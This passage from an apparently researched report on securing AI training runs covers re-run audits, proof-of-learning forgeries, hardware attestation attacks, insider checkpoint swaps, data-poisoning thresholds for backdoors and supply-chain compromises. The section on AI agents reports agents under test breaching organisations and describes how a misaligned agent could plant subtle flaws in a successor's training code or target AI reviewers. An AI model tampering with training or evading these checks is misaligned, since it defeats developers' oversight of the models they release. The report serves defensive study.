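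The largest published example is V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek (2026) describes GPU programs that make both training and inference (running the finished model) repeatable bit for bit. For the attention gradients, each processor adds to a separate total, and the program then combines the totals in a fixed order. GPUs also used to compete for places in a shared buffer when they sent gradients to the parts of the model that process only some of the text, and the software now sets the order beforehand.

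DeepSeek calls the overhead of these programs minimal but doesn't put a number on it. It wanted training to be reproducible, and pretraining, post-training and inference to match bit for bit. It lists easier debugging as one benefit. Outsiders can't test the claim by repeating part of the training, because DeepSeek has released the weights but not the data. An auditor would also need the seeds for any deliberate randomness. For example, DeepSeek rounds some gradients up or down at random to halve network traffic.

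Repeating a run on different hardware is harder. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes a library called RepDL that fixes the rounding and the order of additions, so that training gives identical results on different machines. An auditor without such a library needs the same type of GPU and the same software as the developer.

Reinforcement learning involves inference as well as training, since the model generates its own attempts. Developers usually run these two parts with different software, which gives slightly different probabilities for the same text. *Detent* (2026) lists four projects that have made these probabilities match exactly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, has made a whole reinforcement-learning run reproducible. An auditor could then regenerate the model's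 attempts as well as the training updates, provided the developer had logged every web page and tool response the model received.

Small rounding differences can change the text a model generates. Balusamy and Mohan (2026), in *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction*, ran a model with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise it. When the order of additions was not fixed, repeating a maths question changed the generated text in 17% of comparisons, and sometimes the changed answer was wrong. Fixing the order had almost no effect on speed. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a company's own inference system, also reports a small slowdown, but other reported slowdowns are much larger.

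| Ordered method for inference | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| SGLang, the whole program | About 34% overhead |
| Rewritten matrix multiplication | About 20% less throughput |
| *EigenAI*, matrix multiplication | 2% to 5% less throughput |
| Balusamy and Mohan, adapters | 1.0% to 2.6% more delay |

The rows aren't directly comparable because SGLang's figure covers a complete program and the others cover parts of one. SGLang's figure is probably the best guide to what a developer would notice, although newer methods may have reduced it.

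### Re-running a sample

Even when training is repeatable, someone has to pay to repeat it, but an auditor can reduce the cost by repeating only a random sample of the run. Suppose the developer divides a run of 100,000 steps into 10,000 segments of ten steps each. At every segment boundary, it posts a digest of the full checkpoint in a transparency log. After the run, the auditor picks 100 segments at random, which is 1% of the training. For each one, the developer supplies the starting checkpoint, the data and the settings. The auditor then runs the ten steps and compares the digest of the resulting checkpoint with the one in the log.

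The developer has to post the digests before it learns which segments the auditor will pick. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could tamper only with the other segments, or prepare clean checkpoints for the chosen ones.

A segment counts as altered if its final checkpoint doesn't follow from its starting checkpoint under the declared recipe. A weight swap alters just one segment, because training continues normally from the swapped weights. If an attacker altered m of the N segments and the auditor re-runs n of them, the chance of catching at least one altered segment is:

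```
1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)
```

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n segments out of N. C(N − m, n) is the number of those choices that avoid every altered segment, so the fraction is the chance that the auditor misses them all. With 10,000 segments, the formula gives these results:

| Altered segments | Re-run 100 | Re-run 1,000 | Re-run 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65% | 99.9% |
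| 100 | 63.6% | Over 99.99% | Almost 100% |

Sampling works well against an attacker who has to keep interfering, such as an insider whose altered code feeds extra data into the run for weeks. If only one segment was altered, an auditor who re-runs n of the N segments has an n/N chance of catching it, so a 95% chance would require re-running 95% of the training.

An attacker may need to tamper with only one segment of the run. At 1,000 tokens each, the 250 poisoned documents in Anthropic's research would total 250,000 tokens, and a large run can process more than that in a single step. Poison in one burst might not work as well as poison spread through the data, and later training might weaken it. A weight swap avoids this limitation because the attacker can prepare the new weights over weeks and insert them all at once.

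The auditor can improve the odds of catching a change by choosing some segments deliberately. A crude weight swap makes the weights jump, so the auditor should check the segments where the weights changed most. The auditor should also check segments around crashes and changes of settings, such as the restart from step 40,000 in the earlier example. A careful attacker will avoid the places where they expect a check, so the auditor should still choose other segments at random. Small jobs don't need sampling. Job 212 took less than nine hours on one machine, so the auditor could repeat all of it.

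Storage is also a problem. At 14 bytes per parameter for the weights and the training program's running averages, each checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would take up 14 terabytes, and 10,000 of them would fill 140 petabytes. If training were exactly repeatable, the developer could save every hundredth checkpoint and keep only digests of the rest. The auditor would re-run one unbroken stretch of 100 segments from a saved checkpoint, which is still 1% of the work. But an attacker who altered 100 consecutive segments within one such stretch would go undetected 99% of the time, compared with about 36% if the auditor could pick 100 separate segments.

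### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning, the first well-known scheme of this kind, to let a company show that it did the work of training a model, rather than to check that nothing was changed. The company might need to show this in a dispute with someone who stole the model. During training, it logs checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the settings, the examples used at each step and digests of those examples. A verifier then re-runs some of the stretches between checkpoints.

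In Jia and colleagues' scheme, a verifier repeats parts of the training run and accepts any result within a set distance of the logged weights, because training isn't exactly repeatable. The verifier checks the largest updates instead of a random sample because Jia and colleagues expected forgeries to be easiest to detect there. In their tests on ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 with small images, saving one checkpoint per pass through the data was enough to tell a repeated run from an unrelated model. Many developers already save that many checkpoints, so the scheme added little storage.

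The verifier also tests whether the starting weights look random, to stop someone from starting with a stolen model and claiming to have trained it from scratch. On average, the weights failed this test after only seven training steps on ResNet-20 or one on ResNet-50. A run that starts from an existing model needs a separate proof for that model, so the proofs form a chain much like the provenance records described earlier.

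Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as honest training. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) soon described a way to produce a passing log with less computation. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), a group that included several of the original authors found forgeries that took even less. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists resistance to forgery and use on large models as unsolved problems.

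Repeating a run is a weak check largely because some difference is allowed between the original and repeated weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several different checkpoints can fall within that tolerance. According to *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), someone can also replace training examples with different ones that produce almost the same updates, so a log could list clean documents for a run that used others. An exact comparison of digests would expose even a tiny difference in the weights, but it requires deterministic training, which therefore matters for security as well as debugging.

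### Inspecting chips and training data

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes re-running training to check compliance with agreements between governments that limit large training runs. Each AI chip would occasionally save a digest of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that accounts for the digests they found. The inspectors would then re-run parts of the recorded training.

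This could also help against tampering, because the chip records the digests, which an insider would find harder to fake than entries in the developer's own log. But chip makers would have to change their products, and inspectors would need access to data centres. Shavit's paper describes the design and doesn't test it on a model.

Shavit's design needs training records that are hard to forge. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes ways to make forgery harder. The developer must commit to its random seed in advance, so it can't search for a convenient data order afterwards. The checks also rely on a model doing slightly better on text it has just seen. If a record says the model was trained on certain documents between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint should show this brief improvement on them.

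The memory test takes much less computation than re-running the training, because the verifier only has to measure how well saved checkpoints predict a sample of the text. Choi and colleagues tested their methods on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and on public models with up to about a billion. They reported that the methods caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. The memory test seems better at finding false entries in the list of training documents than at finding omissions. If a run used every listed document plus 250 poisoned ones, the listed documents would still pass.

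### Auditors with different hardware

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method for checking a model that a customer pays another company to train. A third party repeats the training and objects if its result differs. The method is called "optimistic" because everyone accepts the model unless someone objects.

To get the same result on different GPUs, the trainer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than they need and then round, which removes most of the small differences. Sometimes a number is so close to the boundary between two rounded values that one GPU might round it up and another down. The trainer records which way it rounded those numbers, and the auditor rounds them the same way. The method gave exact matches on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with ResNet-50 and a 117-million-parameter version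 of GPT-2.

The extra digits slow training down, and the rounding choices take up storage. The slowdown would be a serious drawback for frontier developers, who save a lot of time by calculating with fewer digits than usual.

*Verde* (2025), from the company Gensyn, avoids the shared rounding choices by fixing the order of additions on every type of GPU. At least two companies do the same training job. If their results differ, a referee compares their digests from halfway through the run, then from halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. In a run of 100,000 steps, about 17 comparisons are enough to find the first step where the digests differ. The referee then narrows the dispute to a single operation and recomputes only that.

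As long as one of the companies is honest, the customer gets the right result. A brief weight swap in one run, which sampling could miss, would show up in the final digests. But the customer has to pay for at least two full runs, which may be reasonable for fine-tuning but is hard to imagine for a frontier model. Both companies also need the training data, which a developer may not want to share.

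### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing its private data or weights. The auditor checks a short proof instead of repeating the training. If the proof covers every step, there are no unchecked steps where someone could briefly tamper with the run. However, the proof takes a long time to produce.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two early systems, VeriML and zkDL, which prove the training of small networks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a third, Kaizen, which takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of the image model VGG-11. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

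*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reduces the work by proving updates to a small set of added weights and leaving the rest of the model fixed. At its reported speeds, proving a 10,000-step job would take 47 to 87 hours. The final proof is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in under a fifth of a second.

| System | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| VeriML | Training calculation on a small image model | 16.7 s, compared with 1.5 s for the calculation itself |
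| zkDL | One update of a 10-million-parameter network | Under 1 s |
| Kaizen | One training step of VGG-11 | About 15 min |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One update of added weights, on 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 s |
| Liang and colleagues | One test of a finished 13-billion-parameter model | 131 s |

The last row has by far the largest model because Liang and colleagues don't prove the training. The developer commits to its finished weights before the auditor chooses some text, so it can't adjust the weights to suit that text. The developer then proves what score the model gets on the text. A backdoored model would pass unless the auditor's text contained the trigger. The 131 seconds come from timing separate parts of the calculation and cover only those parts.

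*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes proofs of training as prototypes and calls training substantially harder to prove than inference. A developer probably could not prove a full frontier run this way in the next few years. Hardware attestation, in which chips sign a record of the code they run, would require neither such a proof nor a second run.

### What a matching re-run proves

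When a re-run produces the same digest as the one in the log, the auditor knows that the declared data, code and settings produce the logged weights. For the parts the auditor re-ran, this rules out swapped weights, altered checkpoints and undeclared data. The auditor still has to check that the last digest in the log matches the released model.

Getting the same model from a repeated run doesn't show that the declared data and code were safe. If someone poisoned the dataset before the developer declared it, the auditor trains on the same poisoned data and gets the same backdoored model. Malicious code in the declared container image would also affect both runs in the same way, unless the auditor rebuilt the container from clean source code.

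A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because a faulty chip can make a calculation error without warning, and a developer can forget to record a setting. The auditor should therefore repeat the segment on a third machine. If the third machine's result matches the auditor's, something went wrong in the original run, but investigators will need access logs and other evidence to find out whether it was an attack.

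## What would stop an insider or intruder from altering a run or forging its record?

A developer can help prevent tampering by removing researchers' control over checkpoints, provenance records and signing keys. This would stop most insiders and anyone with a stolen researcher account. The administrators of the protected systems are harder to guard against. Special hardware helps, although attackers with physical access have bypassed its protections. Re-running part of a training run can reveal tampering, but only after it has happened.

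### A control layer for the training cluster

SLSA Build Level 3 requires that build jobs have no access to the signing key. On a training cluster, researchers would submit jobs to a control layer made up of the scheduler, the storage service and the signing service. Only a few platform administrators could change that layer.

To start a run, a researcher sends a request that names the code, container image, dataset, starting checkpoint and settings. The control layer then takes four steps:

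1. It looks up the digest of each input and rejects any input that nobody has registered.
2. It sets up fresh machines, copies the inputs onto them and starts the job.
3. It hashes each checkpoint that the job saves and moves it to storage that researchers and jobs can read but not change.
4. It writes the provenance record and signs it with a key that never leaves the signing service.

The job still determines the weights, because it does the training, but it can't change the list of inputs in the record.

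Researchers would probably object most to losing direct access to the machines. When a run stalls, an engineer may want to log in to a machine to find the fault, but anyone with full control of that machine can also change the weights in its memory. The control layer could end the current segment before allowing the login, record the login, and then resume the run from the last stored checkpoint on fresh machines. Researchers could keep full access for small experiments, as long as every file from an experiment goes through the control layer before entering a production run.

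### Replacing one checkpoint

In the earlier example, a run crashed at step 46,000 and resumed from checkpoint 9d71…. Suppose a researcher wants it to resume instead from d406…, a copy of that checkpoint that she has trained further on poisoned text.

Without a control layer, she may have write access to the storage that holds the checkpoints. She copies the checkpoint with digest d406… over the original, under the same file name. If the team stores its list of digests in the same place, she edits that too. After the next crash, the job loads her file, and the training log shows an ordinary restart. If jobs sign their own provenance records, she can use their key to sign a record that still lists the original digest, 9d71….

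With the control layer, she has to try something else.

| What she tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Overwriting the stored checkpoint | The storage service rejects the change |
| Starting a job from d406… | The control layer rejects the file, or records its digest and her name if she has registered it |
| Writing a false record | She has no signing key, so readers reject the record |
| Adding code that loads the poisoned weights during the run | The job runs, but the record lists the digest of the altered code |
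| Using a stolen administrator account | She can turn off the protections and have a false record signed |

Altering the training code still works as an attack if nobody reads the code, so the control layer should accept only code that a second person has approved. Protecting against a stolen administrator account requires measures that no single administrator can switch off.

### Limiting what one administrator can do

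Two-person approval is the most direct of these measures. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for changing a dataset, updating a data filter and deploying a model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of rules for frontier developers, suggests enforcing it by splitting a cryptographic key between two people, so that the system carries out the command only when both parts are present. The US government guidance that the draft builds on also suggests rotating the approvers, which makes collusion harder.

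Write-once storage lets people add checkpoints and datasets but stops everyone, even administrators, from changing or deleting them before a set date. An attacker can still add a poisoned file and point the next job at it, so the developer also has to protect the job's settings. Write-once storage is expensive because nobody can delete old checkpoints early to free up space.

A transparency log operated by another organisation stops an administrator from secretly changing a run's record after it is logged. But an administrator who controls the signing service can still send the log a false record.

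After release, an attacker might swap the weights on the servers that answer users. Banerjee and Aarne propose periodically hashing the served weights and comparing them with a reference digest. They would prefer to run the check through a hardware-enforced channel, since a hacked server could report the right digest for the wrong weights. If the developer checks each server once an hour at a random moment, an attacker who swaps the weights for six minutes has a 90% chance of escaping detection. The developer should also hash the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), because an attacker could hide a backdoor's trigger there. Re-hashing against a fixed digest doesn't work during training because the weights change at every step.

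Planted test samples can reveal an altered data filter. The developer adds known malicious documents to the incoming data and counts how many the filter catches. If it normally catches 98%, about 4 out of 200 should get through, and 40 would be a reason to investigate. Whoever alters the filter must not know which samples are planted, or they could make it catch those and let their own malicious documents through. The pipeline also has to remove every planted sample before training.

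Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the filter's stages among separate teams so that no ordinary employee understands the whole pipeline. They acknowledge that this could make the filters worse and concentrate power in the few people who understand all of it. They also warn that many of these security measures slow work enough to deter developers.

### Trusted execution environments

All the measures so far rely on the software that runs the cluster's machines. Anyone who controls that software can normally read or change any job's memory. A trusted execution environment prevents this by having the processor itself protect the job.

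Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP both run the job in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the host machine never has. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends this protection to the GPU and encrypts the traffic between it and the main processor.

Measured start-up produces evidence of which software is running. Before each component starts, the component before it computes its digest and adds that digest to a running value in protected hardware:

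```
new value = H(old value, H(component))
```

Software can add to this value but can't reset it without restarting the machine. The final value therefore depends on every component and their order. If an attacker adds malware to the start-up sequence, its digest changes the final value, and the malware can't undo that change afterwards.

A remote verifier first sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report. The processor combines this number with its measurements and signs the result. A chain of certificates links the signing key to Intel or AMD. The GPU provides a separate report on its firmware and settings, with a certificate chain back to NVIDIA. According to *PAL*M*, the confidential virtual machine must check the GPU's report because the host, which may be hostile, chooses which GPU to connect.

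If both reports are valid, the verifier learns that genuine chips started with particular firmware and a particular software image, and that the protection was on. It doesn't learn whether the software is safe, so somebody has to review the source code and work out what the measurements should be. It also doesn't learn which data the job read later, unless the software hashes the files and adds the hashes to the evidence, as the recorder in Atlas does.

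In the control layer, the developer can run the signing service in a trusted execution environment, so that administrators can't copy its key, and can set the storage service to send training data only to machines that pass attestation.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's H100 GPU doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs, so a secure job on several H100s has to send traffic through the host. The next generation, Blackwell, adds encryption for both.

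### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid (2026) provide the best available measurements for training in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran the same jobs with and without confidential computing on one machine with eight B200 GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) gives inference figures for the older H100.

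| Job | Hardware | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 13% more time per step |
| Training the same model, 8-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 24% more time per step |
| Training a model of about 43 billion parameters that uses only some of its weights for each token | 8 B200s | 11% more time per step |
| Inference, well configured | 4 or 8 B200s | About 1.5% to 3% less output |
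| Inference, unmodified software | 1 B200 | 34% to 39% less output |
| Inference | 1 H100 | About 21% to 30% more delay |

With protection on, the GPU's arithmetic still runs at nearly full speed. Training slows down because GPUs constantly exchange results, and the hardware has to encrypt that traffic. The large inference slowdown on one B200 is mostly a software problem. Protection makes the program wait while each new piece of text is copied from the GPU to the main processor. A modified version that does this copying in the background loses less than 1% of its speed.

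The 24% figure may be a poor guide to 8-bit training in general. Developers use 8-bit numbers to save time, but in this test 8-bit numbers slowed training even without protection, which suggests that the setup was poorly tuned.

An 11% to 13% slowdown would add 10 to 12 days to a three-month run. But Asad and Grunseid measured only one machine, and a frontier run uses thousands. Protection blocks the direct route between a GPU and the network card, so data moving between machines has to pass through the main processors at both ends over a much slower encrypted path. Asad and Grunseid expect a new hardware standard to remove this detour eventually. Until then, the slowdown for a large run could be far above 13%, and nobody appears to have published a measurement.

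Protection also turns off the tools that show engineers where a GPU spends its time, because those tools could leak secrets. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which publishes attestation software and probably benefits from low overhead figures, so an independent repeat of their tests would be useful.

### Attacks on the hardware

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, lists three physical attacks presented at a leading security conference in 2025 and 2026: BadRAM, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. TEE.fail has the most serious consequences for attestation. SecurityWeek reports that researchers with physical access to a server extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD trusted execution environments. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), and some of the machines were fully up to date.

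The stolen keys included some that processors use to sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine appear protected. The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's protection without breaking into the GPU. This was possible because NVIDIA's design relies on the confidential virtual machine on the main processor, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains.

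SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. Chipmakers generally consider sophisticated physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protection, so customers have to rely on locked rooms and guards.

An attacker doesn't always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's first SEV-SNP processors. The attacker first has to run code on outdated firmware. With the secret, they could presumably sign reports that falsely show the machine has newer, safer firmware.

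A developer that wants to catch a remote intruder in its own data centre can still learn a lot from attestation, because it can keep a list of the chips it owns, accept reports only from those, and restrict who can touch them. An outsider checking the developer is in a weaker position, because the developer has physical access to every machine that produces the evidence.

### Execution and hardware rules in the SL5 Standard

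The SL5 Standard tries to close a gap that chipmakers leave for their customers to deal with. The first draft came out in March 2026, and it is named after the top level of a scale that grades security by the strength of the attacker. In it, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They require at least two authorised people to be present in the most sensitive rooms at all times, which would make it harder for one employee to attach a device to a server.

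Machines with direct access to the most valuable weights sit in a "Weight Enclave", a separate network in a single building with no connection to the outside world. Only tested and signed code may run there, and nobody may write code interactively. Even the small programs that perform individual calculations on a chip must be tested and signed, and the chip itself must check their signatures. At start-up, the chip must verify its firmware with keys built in during manufacturing, and reject unsigned firmware even if an attacker fully controls the host. Chips must prove their identity to each other before they exchange data.

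These features have to be in the chip's design before production starts, so the draft tells developers to put them into purchase contracts years ahead. Chipmakers must guard against tampering during design and manufacturing, because a backdoor in the chip could bypass every other control. Developers must inspect critical hardware, for instance by X-ray, and make suppliers pass the same requirements on to their subcontractors.

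Before accepting a delivery of chips, the developer tests a sample to check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. As with re-running a sample of the training, this will probably miss an attacker who altered only a few chips. A well-made backdoor might also pass these tests.

The draft names several gaps in current accelerators:

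- NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the main processor's trusted execution environment to isolate memory and verify code, while the draft wants the accelerator to do both itself.
- Commercial products don't claim to withstand physical attacks.
- Current chips can't stop an attacker from combining operations that are each approved into a sequence that leaks secrets.

The last gap mainly concerns theft, though a hacked host might also be able to change weights by misusing approved operations. Firmware that accepts operations only in an approved order might close the gap. So might merging many operations into one larger program that somebody has checked as a whole.

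Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether suitable chips will arrive in time for their target of 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier developers doesn't reach this level. Some of the draft's most demanding rules also do little for integrity. For example, its limit on how fast data can leave an enclave would slow a thief but not someone altering weights inside.

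### Senior staff who can override the controls

Two-person approval works only if the second person feels free to refuse. An executive can choose a compliant approver, claim that a deadline leaves no time for review, or order an administrator to switch off a rule. Executives may also influence the internal reviews meant to catch them, according to Banerjee and Aarne, who worry most about a sudden jump in AI capabilities, when a chief executive might be tempted to give a very powerful model a secret loyalty.

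Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen have been cited as examples of what concentrated power without accountability can lead to. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, because its diesel cars ran software that recognised an emissions test and behaved differently on the road, much as a backdoored model behaves well under evaluation.

The developer can't remove every override, since somebody has to be able to act in an emergency, but it can make overrides visible. For example, the control layer could automatically notify the board and an outside auditor whenever someone skips an approval. An outside organisation could also hold one part of the split signing key, so that no group of employees could sign a release alone. It would need enough expertise and independence to refuse to sign, and waiting for its signature could delay urgent security fixes.

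The SL5 draft is weak on this point because it lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify that a facility meets the rules. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such self-certification as an open question.

An executive could openly order training data that favours their own interests and call it company policy, perhaps without breaking any rules. Staff would follow normal procedure, and the provenance record would be accurate. Banerjee and Aarne observe that editorial standards and enforced loyalty are already hard to tell apart in human organisations.

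### AI agents that write training code

Developers already use AI agents to write code, and many hope to automate AI research. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a misaligned agent would then have ample opportunity to tamper with its successor's training. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face. An Anthropic model under test published a malicious software package, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Neither incident is known to have involved tampering with a training run, but developers can no longer assume that an agent will stay within its assigned task.

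The control layer can treat an agent like a researcher, who may submit jobs but can't change stored checkpoints or use the signing key. The agent needs its own account for this. If it uses the account of the person who started it, the records will attribute its changes to someone who may never have seen them. Agents should also have no write access to the control layer's code.

Human approval is harder to maintain because agents can produce so much code. If they submit 1,000 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to review, the developer needs about 21 people reviewing for eight hours a day. Tired reviewers will start approving changes they haven't read. The developer could limit human review to code that affects production runs, data filters or security, and let agents experiment freely elsewhere.

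A second AI model could help review code, but a copy of the model that wrote the code may have the same hidden goals. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work, and an AI developer could do the same with its code. An attacker can also target the reviewing model. Thiergart and colleagues warn of code containing text designed to mislead AI reviewers.

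The SL5 draft has AI agents run their experiments in confined environments outside the Weight Enclaves, so a rogue experiment shouldn't be able to reach the production weights. This version contains no measures specifically for misaligned AI, although many of its defences against state attackers would also apply to it. An agent could still propose a real improvement to the training code that also contains a subtle flaw. If the change passed its tests and a tired reviewer signed it, the next run would use it, and the provenance record would correctly list the flawed code as approved.

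## Can a model with a perfect record still be compromised?

A model can pass every check covered so far and still contain a backdoor. Signatures, provenance records, sealed jobs and re-runs all compare what happened with what the developer declared. If the training data was already poisoned when the developer hashed it, the poison is part of the declared input and the checks still pass. The model's behaviour comes largely from this data, and nobody has read all of it. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 375,000 years to get through 15 trillion tokens.

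Probably the strongest objection to integrity levels for AI is that a model with a perfect record could still be compromised. The best available experiment suggests that attackers don't have to poison a large share of the data, which makes the objection more serious.

### The experiment behind the 250 documents

The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, got either half or twice as much. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and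 ran each combination of model size, text amount and poison count three times.

Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model write normally until it saw the trigger, then produce gibberish. The researchers measured perplexity, or how unpredictable the model's text is, with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50.

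Adding 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack didn't work with 100. It worked on the largest models even though they were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which reduced the poison to only 0.00016% of their data. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may cancel out the dilution.

Gibberish is mostly a nuisance, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it during pretraining. Their fine-tuning test is closer to what a real attacker would want. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack, and the model still behaved normally without the trigger.

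It isn't clear how far these results apply to a frontier model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has more than 120 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study, and DeepSeek trained it on more than 120 times as much text. More complex behaviour, such as writing subtly insecure code for certain customers, might take more documents to teach. The researchers also put their poison straight into the training data, but an ordinary quality filter would probably have caught hundreds of random tokens in a row.

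Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives safety training. They call the earlier evidence inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors did survive, but only tested models of up to 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to persist in large models, but hadn't inserted them during pretraining. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

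In the same experiments, it took more poisoned examples to compromise the model when many of them fell in the same training step. This slightly helps an auditor who re-runs a sample of the training, because an attacker who concentrates the poison in one segment to avoid the audit will need more of it.

### What a 99.9% filter lets through

Banerjee and Aarne use the 250-document result to work out how accurate a data filter would need to be. They assume that each document has 1,150 tokens, so about 287,000 poisoned tokens have to reach the model. They then imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters and a filter that catches 99.9% of poison:

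```
poison to plant    287,000 / 0.001             = 287 million tokens
training text      5 trillion × 20             = 100 trillion tokens
poisoned share     287 million / 100 trillion  = 0.00029%
```

If the filter catches only 99%, the attacker needs 29 million tokens. Souly and colleagues give a higher average length of 1,680 tokens, which raises the 99.9% figure to 420 million but doesn't change the conclusion.

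The filter makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to plant 250,000 documents instead of 250. But that may still be feasible. Souly and colleagues estimate that someone who edits Wikipedia just before a snapshot could poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open training set. That is more than 900 times the share in the calculation.

The calculation depends on the 250-document result holding for a model almost 400 times larger than any in the experiment. If the number of documents needed rose in proportion to the training text, the attacker would have to plant about 110 billion tokens, or 0.11% of the total. This is unlikely because the number stayed flat from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but nobody appears to have published a test at frontier scale.

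It also assumes the filter has the same independent chance of catching each poisoned document. But 250,000 documents with the same trigger might look so similar that a filter that caught one would remove nearly all of them, or a skilled attacker might get all of them through. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, by Draganov and colleagues, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned samples even when given an exact description of the attack. In another attack, by Betley and colleagues, neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears in the training data, and the model learns both by generalising from other examples.

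Finally, Banerjee and Aarne assume that the filter never removes clean text, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. A filter that wrongly removed 1% of the clean text would throw away a trillion tokens, about 3,500 times as much text as the attacker planted. A developer short of good text would be tempted to loosen the filter.

### Malicious packages with valid attestations

Attackers have already published malicious software releases whose records were in order. In December 2024, they added malicious code to Ultralytics, a Python library for image recognition. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that they poisoned the cache that the project's publishing workflow used during the build. According to Socket, a software security company, the researcher William Woodruff said that this workflow had produced valid attestations and that PyPI had verified them. He was correcting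 Jocher of Ultralytics, who had said that the attack bypassed PyPI's provenance signing.

At least five similar cases followed in 2026, all on npm, the main public index of JavaScript packages. The one on 11 May hit TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. An attacker proposed a code change, and a badly configured workflow ran it with the project's own permissions. The code poisoned a shared cache. When the real release workflow used that cache, the attacker's code read a login token from the machine's memory and published 84 malicious packages. The worm then spread to packages from other companies, including the AI developer Mistral AI.

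The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) quotes a researcher who said the packages had valid Build Level 3 attestations. SLSA (2026) disputes this. The signatures were genuine, but npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2, and Level 3 forbids both the shared cache and the exposed token. SLSA has an interest in defending its framework, but its published requirements support its position. The TanStack case therefore supports requiring a higher level more than it discredits levels in general.

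The other four attackers used an account or access rights that let them change the project's code:

- Red Hat, 1 June: malware in an extension for a code editor compromised an employee's GitHub account, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026). Unit 42, a security research group, counted at least 32 malicious packages with valid provenance and says that the attacker bypassed code review.
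- AsyncAPI, July: the attacker pushed malicious changes under a placeholder name and let the project's real workflow publish them, as The Hacker News' *Compromised AsyncAPI npm Packages Deliver Multi-Stage Botnet Malware* (2026) reports.
- keyv, 4 August: someone took over the GitHub account behind this widely used caching library and published a poisoned version. Within hours the malware had spread to more than 1,280 packages, according to a commentary in SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*.
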